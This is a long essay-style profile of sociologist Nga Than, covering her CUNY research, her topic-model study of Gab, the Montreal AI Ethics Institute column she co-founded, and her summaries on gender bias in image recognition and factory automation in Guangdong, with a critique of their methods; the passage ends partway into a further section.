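# Nga Than: sociologist, data researcher and writer on AI ethics

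## Sociology training and early research at CUNY, to 2022

Nga Than is a sociologist and data researcher who studies social media, work and migration, and writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She trained at the Graduate Center, the doctoral school of the City University of New York (CUNY). In 2021 she co-founded a column on the sociology of AI ethics at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and in 2025 she was first author of a journal article testing whether language models can do the work of human research coders. Her work is of interest because she both uses machine learning to study people and writes as a sociologist about the people and organisations that build it.

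### Doctoral study and projects at CUNY

From January 2019 to December 2022, Than was a graduate student researcher at the New Media Lab, a Graduate Center laboratory for digital scholarship. Her profile page there, *Nga Than*, lists her fields as computational social science, social media, international migration, entrepreneurship, and work and occupations. She was also a research affiliate at the University at Buffalo and a podcast and research affiliate at the Queens Podcast Lab, a CUNY group that, according to its *about us* page, makes and promotes free scholarly podcasts. Her funders included the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, the German Academic Exchange Service, Taiwan's Huayu Enrichment Scholarship and several CUNY grant programmes.

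The New Media Lab lists four projects under her name. One was about how online platforms manage the people who find work through them. It covered Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire freelancers, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they pay for small tasks such as labelling images. The project won the lab's data analysis and visualisation award in October 2019. Another, on podcasts and public pedagogy, won a digital teaching award in June 2021. Little public information is available on either project, and the lab gives no findings for them. For a third, "High-Value Men and Alt-Right Women", it gives only the title. The fourth, on the social network Gab, became her dissertation.

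In spring 2020 Than taught Data Mining, a graduate methods course at Hunter College, to 15 students, most of them taking master's degrees. The pandemic moved the class online halfway through. The software and textbooks were free and the students already had a Slack workspace for informal talk, but Than (2020) argued in *Communities and Emotions in the Digital Classroom* that these tools were not enough, because the students had lost what sociologists call a "community of practice" (an informal group whose members learn from one another) and the shared emotional energy of meeting in a room. Her evidence was her own observation and the students' written reflections from one class in an exceptional semester, so it supports an account of that class better than a theory of online teaching. She planned a course on the sociology of the gig economy for the following autumn.

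As a Mellon digital publics fellow at the Graduate Center's Center for the Humanities from 2020 to 2022, Than was lead researcher on a survey about public scholarship at CUNY. The team used Polis, an open-source tool that uses machine learning to group people who vote alike. Participants agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. In *Countermapping the Humanities @ CUNY*, a post by the team for Humanities for All, Than said her role was to "unveil what is in the 'black box'" of Polis for colleagues from other disciplines.

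Riley, Than and Sullivan reported the results in *Countermapping the Humanities* (2023). The survey drew 154 participants, and Polis sorted 124 of them into opinion groups. Many agreed that CUNY has a responsibility to serve its communities, but many disagreed about how the public humanities relate to social justice. The team had recruited mainly through the Center's mailing lists and social media accounts, so the agreement came largely from people already drawn to its work. The researchers called the survey a pilot and warned against relying on the software's groupings alone. Riley also coded and analysed outcomes by hand, and the team compared the two sets of results.

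Than completed her doctorate in June 2023 with a dissertation on Gab. Her advisor was Jessie Daniels, who has written on white supremacy and the internet, and the committee members were Juan Battle, Erica Chito-Childs and Maria Y. Rodriguez.

### Reading by hand and reading by machine

Than calls herself a mixed-methods scholar, meaning that she combines qualitative evidence, such as interviews, with quantitative or computational analysis. According to *Nga Than*, her author note in the urban studies journal Metropolitics, she uses interviews and computational social science to study entrepreneurship, immigration and social media.

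Computational social science is the study of social life with computer methods such as automated text analysis, often on large digital datasets. Its boundaries are loose, and the sociologist Tina Law told the Stone Center (2022) at the Graduate Center that it has many definitions. Much of the necessary skill lay outside the traditional sociology curriculum, and Than learned and shared some of it through informal groups. According to the *Nga Than* page on CUNY Academic Commons, she joined the university's R and Python user groups and, in March 2021, invited members to a workshop on word embeddings, a technique that turns words into lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

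In qualitative coding, the older method, a researcher reads texts and assigns each passage to categories that she has defined or is still developing. Suppose a freelancer says in an interview that he lost a month's work because of one bad review. The researcher might code the passage "ratings" and "income loss", then compare it with every other passage that has those codes. The method's strength is that a person reads each passage in context, but a small team can code only some thousands of passages, and Gab's users had written millions of posts.

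### The Gab study

Gab is a social network, founded in 2016, that works like a mixture of Facebook and Twitter and removes very little of what its users post. It drew people whom larger platforms had banned. Many belonged to the alt-right, a loose set of mostly American movements that grew up online and spread white nationalist ideas. Than wrote in *The Social World of Gab* that little was known about how the alt-right communicated with its audience. On her project page, she set out to study what Gab's users talked about, how their networks were built and how information moved among them. *Welcome to Gab* (2020), the first published result, examined what users talked about. Than wrote it with Rodriguez, of the University at Buffalo, and two other CUNY researchers, Diane Yoong and Friederike Windel.

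They drew a random 5% sample from a public archive of just over 10 million posts running to July 2019. They kept only posts that both Gab's language label and a Google language detector marked as English, then removed spam and the automatic greeting that every new member receives. That left 403,469 posts by 40,375 users, about ten each on average.

The team sorted these posts with a structural topic model, which finds groups of words that occur together in many documents and lets their share vary with facts about each document. The software first discards word order, drops words such as "the" and "of", and cuts the rest to their stems, so that "immigration" and "immigrating" both become "immigrat". This reduces each post to a list of stems and counts. The researcher chooses the number of topics but does not define them. The model then finds that number of word groups which, mixed in varying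 proportions, best account for the counts.

Than and colleagues illustrate the mixture with a post that is 70% about "American first", 20% about "border control" and 10% about everything else. Some invented word frequencies show how the arithmetic runs. Take the word "wall":

| Topic | Share of the post | How often the topic uses "wall" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| American first | 70% | 1% of its words | 0.70% |
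| Border control | 20% | 6% of its words | 1.20% |
| All others | 10% | 0.1% of its words | 0.01% |
| Whole post | 100% | | 1.91% |

Under the model, just under 2% of the words in such a post would be expected to be "wall", and most of those would come from the border control topic, although it fills only a fifth of the post. The probability of word *w* in document *d* is the sum over topics *k* of θ(*d,k*) × β(*k,w*), where θ is the topic's share of the document and β is the word's share of the topic. To fit the model, the software starts with the known word counts and searches for the values of θ and β that make them likely.

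The "structural" part is a regression on top of this, which lets the expected share of each topic in a document vary with facts about the document, called covariates. The team used two covariates, the account's number of followers and whether Gab had flagged the account as a bot. If a topic filled 2% of the average post from unflagged accounts and 5% from flagged ones, the estimated gap would be three percentage points. This association would not establish that bots made the topic popular.

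The final model had 85 topics, and the three largest made up about 14% of the material. One of these, topic 39, plainly concerned support for Donald Trump, and its most frequent words were "trump", "maga" and "gabfam". The other two are harder to interpret because their most frequent words would fit almost any forum. Topic 7 had "just", "can", "people", "don't", "know", "say" and "want", and topic 14 had "one", "good", "work", "thing", "way", "really" and "that". Than and colleagues read topic 7 as users airing their opinions and beliefs, and as a coded call to defend free speech. They read topic 14 as talk about the freedom to speak that Gab promises. They drew on sample posts and earlier scholarship about the alt-right for both readings.

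In the covariate analysis, topic 13 was associated with both bot accounts and large followings. It had no clear theme, and the team suggested that automated reposting might have produced it.

The team also looked at which topics tended to appear in the same posts. Three topics were junctions in that network: denial of the Holocaust (topic 19), the "red pill" (topic 27) and contempt for the mainstream media (topic 35). The red pill comes from the film *The Matrix*, whose hero swallows one to see the truth about his world, and on Gab it stood for conversion to alt-right beliefs. The team pointed out that earlier researchers, who had measured Gab with toxicity scores and counts of three-word sequences, had not found a theme like the red pill with those measures.

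Than and colleagues based their argument about content moderation, the rules by which a platform removes or restricts posts, on these three topics. Holocaust denial is verifiably false, but they feared that deleting it would reinforce the story of a silenced minority, while leaving it alone was "at best undesirable". Correcting it seemed no easier, because users who despise the mainstream press will not accept a correction from it. They also cited an experiment led by Christopher Bail in which Twitter users, especially Republicans, became more polarised after seeing opposing views. Than's team advised studying how the community forms before intervening in it. They took the hashtag #Gabfam as a sign that members were building a community, contrary to the picture of the extremist as a lone wolf, and cautioned against dismissing Gab's users as unintelligent attention-seekers.

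The diagnosis is sensible, but the paper was meant to develop moderation strategies and ends with a dilemma. Its data could hardly have supported more, because posts from a platform that barely moderates cannot show the effects of moderation.

### How well the study holds up

Using too few topics might merge Holocaust denial into a general topic of antisemitism, and using too many might split it into fragments. Either would change its place at a junction of the network, so the choice of 85 topics matters. In their methods section, Than and colleagues wrote that 85 topics gave the highest semantic coherence, a measure of how often a topic's leading words appear in the same documents. In the results section, they wrote that coherence was "not optimal" between 80 and 90 topics, and neither was the model's ability to predict text withheld from it. These statements cannot both be true of the same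 comparison. The team also ran models with 15 to 40 topics, and 85 may have beaten those while falling short of some other number, but the paper does not say so.

The contradiction does not invalidate the study, because no agreed rule exists for choosing the number of topics, as the team acknowledged, and a researcher may reasonably accept lower coherence to get finer topics. But the study lacks a check on whether topics 19, 27 and 35 would still appear, and remain at the junctions, if the model were fitted again with 60 and with 100 topics. The sample posts show that Holocaust denial existed on Gab, but without that check, the finding that it was central is provisional.

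Some of the paper's conclusions also go further than its data support. Than and colleagues wrote that the three largest topics suggest that "the majority of posts" concern Gab's free-speech policy and the Trump presidency. The combined share of those topics is 14%, which is well short of a majority, though far more than the 3.5% they would hold if all 85 topics were equal in size.

The study's boldest claim is that its results "conclusively categorize" Gab as an alt-right platform, where earlier researchers had called it right-leaning. A topic model cannot establish this, because it has no "alt-right" category and no threshold for a platform to meet. It will find 85 topics in any large body of text, and people then name them. A footnote explains that the team had decided to use "alt-right" for the discourse on Gab before running the model. Testing the claim would require a comparison, such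 as fitting the same model to posts from a mainstream conservative forum and from a known alt-right one. It would also require two people to label a random sample of posts independently, with a published figure for how often they agreed. The study does support the narrower but still useful claim that alt-right themes were common on Gab and connected to much of the other discussion there.

Other work on Gab also raises the question of whether the archive was complete. In 2018 a team of computer scientists published what they described as the first characterisation of the network, based on 22 million posts by 336,000 users between August 2016 and January 2018. Than and colleagues described their source as all Gab posts up to July 2019, a year and a half later, yet it held fewer than half as many posts. Different rules for counting reposts and replies might explain the gap, or the archive may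 have been incomplete. Than and colleagues don't explain the difference or cite the 2018 study. A random sample of 400,000 is large enough to estimate topic shares, but only if the archive is sound. The earlier team had found a wide variety of users on Gab and noted anecdotal evidence that it was the alt-right's new hub, so the 2020 label is less of a departure than it sounds.

Later research also places Gab's users on the far right but differs somewhat on what to call them. *Welcome to #GabFam*, a qualitative study, describes an "ideologically eclectic" far-right community held together by fear of persecution by large technology companies. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report analyzes dynamics on alt-platform Gab* places users closer to open white Christian nationalism. That analysis also covers people who joined after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, so its population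 differs somewhat from the 2020 sample.

Than, too, wrote of the "far right" in her dissertation. She expanded her analysis from the 5% sample to the full archive of about 10 million posts, added word embeddings and qualitative reading to the topic models, and examined how talk about race had developed on Gab. She argued that Gab was an opportunistic innovation that grew as larger networks expelled extremists after the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, and that the ideas circulating on it continued an older white supremacist ideology.

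## The Montreal AI Ethics Institute column and its case for sociology, 2021

In January 2021, while still working on her dissertation about Gab, Than began writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute about the people who build AI. Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the institute, an international non-profit, in 2018. According to its *About* page, its purpose is to spread AI ethics literacy, so that citizens, policymakers and business leaders know enough to judge what AI does to society. It publishes a newsletter, a plain-language dictionary of AI terms and a series of long reports called *The State of AI Ethics*, and it takes part in public consultations on AI policy.

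Than founded the column, "The Sociology of AI Ethics", with Gupta and Iga Kozlowska. Kozlowska had a doctorate in sociology from Northwestern University, where she studied how memories of communism shaped European integration, and she worked on Microsoft's Ethics & Society team. Gupta was a machine learning engineer at Microsoft and the institute's principal researcher. Their opening statement includes a short biography of each author but no account of how Than came to join. All three signed it, and nothing in it separates her views from theirs.

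### The case for arriving early

In *The Sociology of AI Ethics (Column Introduction)*, published on January 19, 2021, Kozlowska, Than and Gupta argued that AI has "a social sciences deficit". Technologists build most AI systems, often with datasets detached from the setting they came from. Social scientists usually get involved after release, to assess the harms and benefits. The three wanted them involved from the first idea for a product through its maintenance.

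They did not explain why the timing matters, but a hiring tool illustrates it. By the time the tool is on sale, its makers have decided what counts as a good employee and which past records the software should learn from, and customers have built the tool into their routines. A sociologist who arrives then can report that it favours some applicants over others, but changing the definition of a good employee would mean starting again.

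The statement puts the phrase about the deficit in quotation marks but gives no source. The phrase matches the title of *AI's social sciences deficit*, an article by Mona Sloane, a research fellow at New York University, and a colleague. Their complaint was slightly different. They wrote that technologists were already turning to social scientists to repair harmful or biased AI, but would do better to draw on the whole of social science and not only its quantitative methods. A company could follow the column's advice but not theirs by hiring quantitative social scientists on the first day and never interviewing anyone.

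The demand for early involvement rests on Kozlowska and colleagues' view of AI as a set of socio-technical systems. A socio-technical system is a technology considered together with the people and organisations that build and use it, and the rules they follow. Suppose two hospitals run identical software to rank patients by urgency. In one, nurses often overrule the ranking, and in the other, managers discourage them from doing so. Some patients will wait longer in the second hospital, and an engineer who inspects only the code will not find out why. If AI is partly a social practice, as the three believed, people who study social practices can contribute to its design.

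They said that developers already hear about the individual user from designers, user researchers and legal staff. A sociologist would also ask how a technology affects groups, institutions, nations and cultures, and how these in turn shape the technology. The statement's example is a face recognition tool that fails for one Black woman testing it. A developer might log this as a single fault. The "sociological imagination", the sociologist C. Wright Mills's term for seeing private troubles as part of wider social patterns, would prompt the developer to ask whether the tool fails for Black women in general.

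Kozlowska and colleagues also recommended an intersectional approach, which means examining race and gender together and not one at a time. An invented test of 1,000 faces shows the difference this can make:

| Group | Faces | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| White women | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Black men | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Black women | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All women | 350 | 21 | 6% |
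| All Black people | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

The overall error rate looks respectable. A team that compared women with men, and then Black people with white people, would notice a problem but badly underestimate it. The team would have to look at race and gender together to see that the tool fails for Black women three times in ten. The one tester's bad experience could not have established this, since poor lighting might have caused it, but it was a good reason to run the test.

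Developers who look beyond the user also consider people who never touch the system. The three urged developers to ask how a technology will shift the balance of power, for instance between employers and employees. Kozlowska described such a case that May, in a piece that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) reprinted in its July report. Drawing on Alec MacGillis's book *Fulfillment*, she wrote about Amazon software that measures each employee's "time off task". She quoted a company lawyer as saying that the system generates warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Some employees were afraid to take time to use the toilet. The supervisor is the user here, and the software saves supervisors time, so it could have passed a user test.

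The statement's last question for developers is whether to build a system at all. Kozlowska and colleagues thought that sociology protects against technological determinism, which they defined as the belief that technology inevitably brings social progress. Scholars often use the term more broadly, for the idea that technology drives social change in either direction. A developer who doesn't assume that technology brings progress can decide that a product should not exist. The argument about timing is strongest for this question, because someone who evaluates a system after release is too late to prevent it.

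### Would earlier involvement change products?

The three wrote that their own discipline, sociology, was "a little late to the party", behind psychology, anthropology, computer science and other fields, because too many sociologists had assumed that machines were not social and so not their concern. They added that developers are not solely responsible for making AI ethical, and that better technology cannot solve many old social problems.

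The admission about lateness leaves open why the team's newcomer should be a sociologist, and the history of the statement's own example complicates the answer. In an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), the historian Edward Higgs credited Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, among others, with pointing out that commercial systems trained on white faces performed badly on darker-skinned people, especially women. Their work supports the column's advice to look at groups, and its complaint that harms come to light late, since the systems were already commercial products. But Buolamwini and Gebru are computer scientists, so their work also shows that people trained in computing can ask the sociological question. The three allowed for this, saying they wanted new perspectives from any field.

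A more serious weakness is that the statement contains no case in which a social scientist joined a project early and the product changed as a result. Kozlowska held the kind of job that the column recommends, yet the statement includes no example of a design that her team altered. An introduction to a column does not have to be a research paper, and an employer's confidentiality rules might have kept such examples out. Even so, the central claim is plausible, but its authors had not tested it.

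Kozlowska herself gave a reason for doubt in April 2021, when she summarised a paper by Jacob Metcalf and others on algorithmic impact assessments, in which organisations describe the likely effects of a system. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Kozlowska (2021) explained that the impacts a team measures are only stand-ins for harm. She imagined a company that allows results for different groups to differ by no more than 10%. If the company reads this as ten percentage points, a face recognition system that fails for 1% of white men and 10% of Black women will pass. The measure leaves out what repeated failure does to a person and how much money she loses.

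The paper's other objection was that no outside body could make a company act on an assessment, so a team could write one and change nothing. Kozlowska also said that few product teams hire people with a background in psychology or social science. That agrees with the column's diagnosis, but she gave no figures.

A sociologist who joins the team on the first day could still be as powerless as the assessment. At Amazon, she might have predicted that constant measurement would make workers afraid to take breaks, but a company that wanted faster work might have gone ahead anyway. Early advice helps most when developers would want to avoid a harm if they knew about it. When the harm comes from what the customer is paying for, a veto or a law has to back the advice. Kozlowska and colleagues asked for sociologists to be present but did not say what authority those sociologists should have.

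The column's case is stronger for the many design decisions that are less adversarial than that. In her piece on speed, Kozlowska considered software that grades exams. The teacher saves time and may spend it with students, but could also lose the knowledge of them that comes from reading their work. One student might be glad to escape a teacher's bias, while another might see no point in trying hard for a machine. A developer cannot settle this by reasoning about an average user. Kozlowska proposed doing research early in the design with the people affected and, for consequential decisions, requiring a person to confirm the system's result before anyone acts on it. This requirement is much easier to include at the start than to add after schools have cut teachers' grading hours.

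To find out whether early involvement works, researchers would have to separate the effect of having a social scientist from the effect of having one early. A large company with 30 comparable product teams could choose ten by lottery to get a social scientist at the planning stage, ten to get one shortly before release and ten to get none. Without the lottery, the most careful teams would volunteer, and the sociologist would get credit for results that came from their carefulness. Each team would record in advance what harms it expected. A year after release, researchers would compare design changes, abandoned projects, error rates for different groups and complaints. The column's argument would gain real support if the early teams changed more and harmed fewer people than the late ones, and would lose support if they only wrote longer documents.

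Few companies would agree to such a lottery, and failed or abandoned designs seldom become public. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker but more practical, and recent cuts may make one possible. In May 2026 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's call for contributors to its *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)* invited essays on how practitioners keep working "when budgets shrink and ethics offices close". The call gives no count of closures, so it is evidence of what worried the institute's editors but not of how common the cuts are. Where a company has closed such an office, researchers could compare the products it released before and after. They would need to allow for other changes, because a firm that cuts its ethics staff is often cutting elsewhere too.

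### The column's run

The three promised a piece every week. Most were research summaries, the institute's format for retelling another author's paper for a general audience, with some comment by the summariser. The main claims in them therefore belong to the original papers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Sociology of AI Ethics* page and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Columns* page identify who wrote what:

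| Part | Date in 2021 | Writer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 19 | Kozlowska, Than and Gupta | Introduction |
| 2 | February 2 | Than | Gender bias in image recognition |
| 3 | February | Kozlowska | Web search engines |
| 4 | February 14 | Than | Factory automation in China |
| 5 | February or March | Kozlowska | Facebook's algorithms and their users |
| 6 | February or March | Kozlowska | Whether data are neutral |
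| 7 | March 15 | Than | Sociological approaches to AI |
| 8 | March or April | Kozlowska | The politics of everyday objects |
| 9 | April 4 | Kozlowska | Algorithmic impact assessments |
| 10 | May 2 | Kozlowska | Speed and automation |
| 11 | May 24 | Kozlowska | Race and digital society |
| 12 | September 21 | Than and Khoa Lam | AI development in Vietnam |

The column nearly kept its weekly pace at first, with seven parts in eight weeks, and then slowed. After the introduction, Kozlowska wrote seven pieces, Than wrote four (one jointly), and Gupta wrote none.

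The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published the eleventh part in late May and the twelfth nearly four months later. In the twelfth, *Challenges of AI Development in Vietnam*, Than and Lam (2021) offered their own analysis instead of a summary. They extended the case for early attention from a product to a country, criticising Vietnam's national AI strategy for leaving out ethics while the industry there was still young. This was probably the last part, and the institute's site no longer lists the series among its current columns.

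The institute also reprinted much of the series in its reports. In the April 2021 volume, which included Higgs's essay, the editors reprinted Than's piece on gender bias and thanked her and seven other outside contributors of research summaries. The July volume had a section named after the column, with three of Kozlowska's pieces. The Vietnam article followed in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, where the editors thanked Than and Lam.

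No further volume appeared for more than three years. Gupta died on September 30, 2024. Butalid, who had returned to lead the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that year, wrote the foreword to its seventh volume, *The State of AI Ethics* (2025). The institute remains active, with an eighth volume in November 2026 and a newsletter with more than 15,000 subscribers.

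## Than's research summaries on gender bias, factory automation and the sociology of AI

Than wrote three of the column's research summaries alone. Her own contributions were her choice of papers and the remarks she added.

### Gender bias in image recognition

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell services that return a short list of labels for a photograph, such as "official" or "black hair". Social scientists had begun using them because labelling thousands of images by hand takes weeks. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias In Image Recognition Systems (Research Summary)*, published on February 2, Than (2021) summarized *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, a study by Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) of whether these services treat women and men alike.

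The team chose members of the 115th US Congress because they all have the same job and their official portraits look much alike. Nearly all wear business clothes and face the camera in front of a plain background or a flag. If software describes the women in these portraits very differently from the men, the pictures themselves are unlikely to be the main reason. The team also downloaded 198,170 images that the politicians had posted on Twitter, which are closer to the untidy material researchers usually collect. For a sample of 9,250 of these, online workers saw the software's labels mixed with labels from other pictures and ticked the ones that fitted.

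Most of the analysis concerned Google Cloud Vision and revealed two kinds of bias. Identification bias means that a system correctly recognises members of one group less often than members of another. Content bias means that a system gives different kinds of label to different groups, even though the labels may all be correct.

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Official portraits in which the software found the person | 75.5% | 85.8% |
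| Of the people whom human checkers saw in Twitter images, share the software also found | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Expected labels per portrait for physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Expected labels per portrait for occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The first two rows measure how well the software identified people. It rarely reported a person who was not there, so nearly all its errors were people it missed, and it missed women more often than men. The other two rows measure content, after adjusting for party, race and age.

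Content bias can occur because the software returns only a small share of the labels that would be true of a photograph. A portrait of a congresswoman might be correctly labelled "politician", "suit", "flag" and "brown hair". If the software returns only "brown hair", that label is still correct, so the software would score perfectly on a test that asks people whether each label is right. The bias appears only when someone compares the labels with what the pictures contain. More than half of the congresswomen received the label "hairstyle", and hardly any congressmen did. Yet by the team's count, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. The only occupation the software gave to women more often than men was "television presenter". Amazon's service labelled some of the women "girl" and "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34.

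Than reported the percentages accurately but was less careful with some of the terms. She wrote that Schwemmer and colleagues called content bias "conditional demographic parity", but that term refers to a fairness standard that a biased system fails to meet. Suppose 100 women and 100 men in a set of portraits wear suits. To meet the standard, the software should return the label "suit" equally often for both groups. If it returns the label for 40 of the women and 80 of the men, every label is correct but the software fails the standard. The mistake is partly due to the paper's wording, because Schwemmer and colleagues introduced the term directly after describing the bias. They later called what they measured "disparity".

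She also described the Twitter percentages as accuracy, when they are the share of people the software found, and called the two sets of pictures "treatment and control", although the study had no treatment. A slightly more important slip was her claim that the software often classed congresswomen as girls in the Twitter images. The study found that about 5% of the images congresswomen posted received the label "girl", against 1.5% of those posted by congressmen, and some of those pictures may have shown actual girls. The portraits provide stronger evidence that the software labels grown women as girls. These slips don't alter the main result.

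Than's own remarks open and close the piece. She began with the arrests that followed the attack on the US Capitol four weeks earlier, which police had made partly by using face recognition, and cited two researchers who opposed the technology even when it identified the right people. This is only loosely related to the study, because the police matched faces to names, while Schwemmer's team tested whether software detects a person and how it labels her. Bias in detection or labeling is a reason to test face recognition for bias, but it doesn't show how large any such bias would be.

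She ended by asking, without answering, whether image recognition should be in everyday commercial use at all and, if so, how a person or an organisation could find out whether it amplifies social biases. The study partly answers the second question, since its method would work outside universities. A newspaper that wanted to label its photo archive could first run the software on portraits of people who share a job, record by hand what each picture shows, and compare the results. Without this check, a search of the archive for "businessperson" might return too few women, and editors would find no wrong labels to correct because the problem would be missing labels. The first question has no single answer, because a missing label does little harm in a holiday album but considerable harm in software that ranks job applicants.

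Google had removed the gender labels from its service by the time the study came out, so the identification figures describe a feature that customers can no longer use. According to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), newer models increasingly describe physical features instead of stating a gender, but many of those features still carry gender associations.

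*VisBias* (2025), which tests models that describe images in sentences, has the closest later parallel to content bias. The words that distinguished descriptions of women from those of white men included "hair", "makeup" and "blouse". This is weaker evidence than the congressional portraits, because the women may have been wearing blouses. "Hair" is stronger evidence if the men in the images also had hair and the models didn't mention it.

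Newer models are also much better at recognising women, at least in clear pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four openly available models on pictures that gave no clue to gender. They generated images of faceless or hidden figures at work in 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", the models usually answered "male", even for jobs that women dominate. They guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although about 92% of American hairdressers are women.

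The researchers then compared the models' internal representation of each image with their representations of words such as "mother" and "father". For several occupations, the image's representation was closer to the female words partway through processing, but this tendency weakened before the models answered. The images were artificial and the question allowed only two answers, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. They are still relevant to Than's question about commerce, because a company with a compulsory gender field in its database would ask the same question thousands of times a day.

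The image generators tested in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) showed a different pattern. They followed the stereotype for both male and female professions, and favoured men where there was no stereotype. Men appeared in 61% of the 965 generated pictures. The share was 93% for stereotypically male professions, 22.5% for stereotypically female ones and 68.3% for the rest.

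### Robots in Guangdong's factories

On February 14, Than (2021) wrote about industrial robots in *Upgrading China Through Automation*. The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei had sent her an early draft of an article that Lei (2022) later published under the same main title. The draft drew on interviews with 92 people in the southern province of Guangdong between 2017 and 2019. They were local officials, managers of electronics companies, and current and former workers.

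Lei studied techno-developmentalism, a state development policy that puts technological advance and industrial upgrading first. In Guangdong, local governments subsidised companies that replaced workers with robots. Officials believed technology and talented people would upgrade the economy, and their performance reviews depended on the spread of robots. They seemed unconcerned about the workers. Most low-skilled workers were migrants from elsewhere in China, and officials assumed they would go home if they lost their jobs to machines.

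The managers were more sceptical. Consumer electronics had become so delicate that robots could not keep up with the assembly, and new models came out so often that engineers were constantly redesigning the production lines. Robots were useful for dirty, dull and dangerous tasks, but managers had come to appreciate people again for much of the other work. One said that "the human body is magic". The managers also said that demand for labour in Guangdong had fallen because companies had moved production to cheaper countries such as Vietnam, not because of robots.

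The same managers exaggerated their robots' abilities to officials and journalists. A high-tech reputation gave companies access to subsidies and contracts, and some cheated to get them. According to Lei's published abstract, officials did not stop this because local governments had set numerical targets for automation and needed the companies to meet them, so exposing a useless robot would have hurt an official's own figures.

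Workers' opinions varied with their stage of life, in Than's account:

| Age | View of robots | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Twenties | Welcomed them | Expected to find service work through online platforms or learn to operate robots |
| Thirties | Worried most | Needed steady jobs to support their children |
| Forties | Indifferent | Planned to retire soon to their home towns |

Than's summary mistakenly presents the local robot drives as a response to "Made in China 2025", a national industrial plan announced in 2015. The plan endorsed a campaign that was already under way. Lei's abstract dates the drives to the early 2010s, and Wu and Sun (2025), in *Little to Lose*, found the slogan "replace humans with robots" in government publications from 2012 and a fund for the purpose in the city of Dongguan from 2014.

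Than added a call for more research on automation outside the Global North, the world's richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America. She predicted that more developing countries would adopt policies like China's, but gave no evidence. Lei's findings support her call better than this prediction does. A researcher who knew only American factories would probably ask whether robots were cheaper than workers, but might never think to ask whether a manager had bought one to please the local government. Than followed her own advice that September, when she and Lam wrote about Vietnam.

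Wu and Sun have since studied the same province on a larger scale. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, they surveyed 2,445 production workers and more than 600 companies in 19 Guangdong cities, visited 34 factories and interviewed people at 76 companies. Only 2% of the workers said they had lost their job or been moved to another post because of new technology in the previous two years. Among those who had seen automation in their unit, 28% reported a pay rise and 7% a pay cut. Of those with experience of automation, 63% said the work had become less strenuous. Still, about 47% of all the workers thought a machine could take over their job within five to ten years.

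These results fit Lei's finding that most workers supported automation, but they probably make automation look better than it was. The survey reached only people who still had jobs, at a time when nearly 90% of the companies were short of labour. A government bureau distributed the questionnaires, and the sample was not representative. Wu and Sun argued that the bureau would, if anything, have wanted to exaggerate the harm.

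They found no effect of age on workers' fear of losing their jobs to robots, which seems to contradict the pattern in Than's summary. Both may be right if worry is low in the twenties, high in the thirties and low again in the forties, because a statistical model that tests for a steady rise or fall with age will show no effect. The age groups in Lei's study may also have been too small to generalise from, since the 92 interviews included officials and managers.

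Household registration, or *hukou*, did matter. It ties a Chinese citizen's access to schools and welfare to an official home town. Local workers were more worried than migrants, who had less to lose. Migrants were less likely to have a formal contract, and most could not send their children to the city's public schools. Many also had land at home to fall back on. The officials Lei interviewed were partly right that migrants could leave, but migrants found leaving easy to contemplate because they had received so little in the city.

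Wu and Sun's interviews also suggest that subsidies mattered less than Lei's emphasis on the state implies. Managers mostly gave commercial reasons for automating, such as rising orders and the shortage of workers. One said the company "would have automated anyway", and one owner had not applied for the subsidy because of the paperwork. The difference may come from the choice of companies. Lei studied electronics assembly, where robots performed poorly and their symbolic value mattered more, while Wu and Sun covered eight sectors, including cars, chemicals and food.

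Neither study followed workers over time. In *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, a working paper from SOAS University of London, Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026) used a national survey that interviewed the same households repeatedly between 2014 and 2022. They scored each occupation by its share of routine tasks, which are the easiest to automate. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 12% lower income among otherwise similar workers. The gap widened with age, from about 3% at 20 to nearly 22% at 70. Older workers in Lei's study may have been the calmest because they were about to leave the factory, rather than because they had the least to lose by staying.

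The working paper also casts doubt on the plans of the youngest workers, who were in their twenties and had told Lei they expected to find work on service platforms. People in routine jobs were more likely than others to move into higher-status occupations, mainly because they started near the bottom. But a factory worker who moves to a low-skilled service job, much as these workers planned to, can rise in status and earn less.

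However, income was higher in provinces with more exposure to imported robots. Robots may raise output and create better-paid work in a province while lowering the value of the routine tasks they replace. The results are correlations, and people in routine jobs may differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

Guangdong's government now gives more attention to workers than the officials Lei described did. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, it has pledged 5 billion yuan over three years to retrain industrial workers. But it still puts technology first. Wu and Sun noted that in November 2023 it had promised at least 100 billion yuan by 2027 for new technology in industrial companies.

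### A map of the sociology of AI

Than's last solo summary moved from single studies to the whole field. *Sociological Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Than, March 15, 2021) summarized a literature survey by Zheng Liu, who had searched three academic databases for sociological research on AI and sorted it into three categories.

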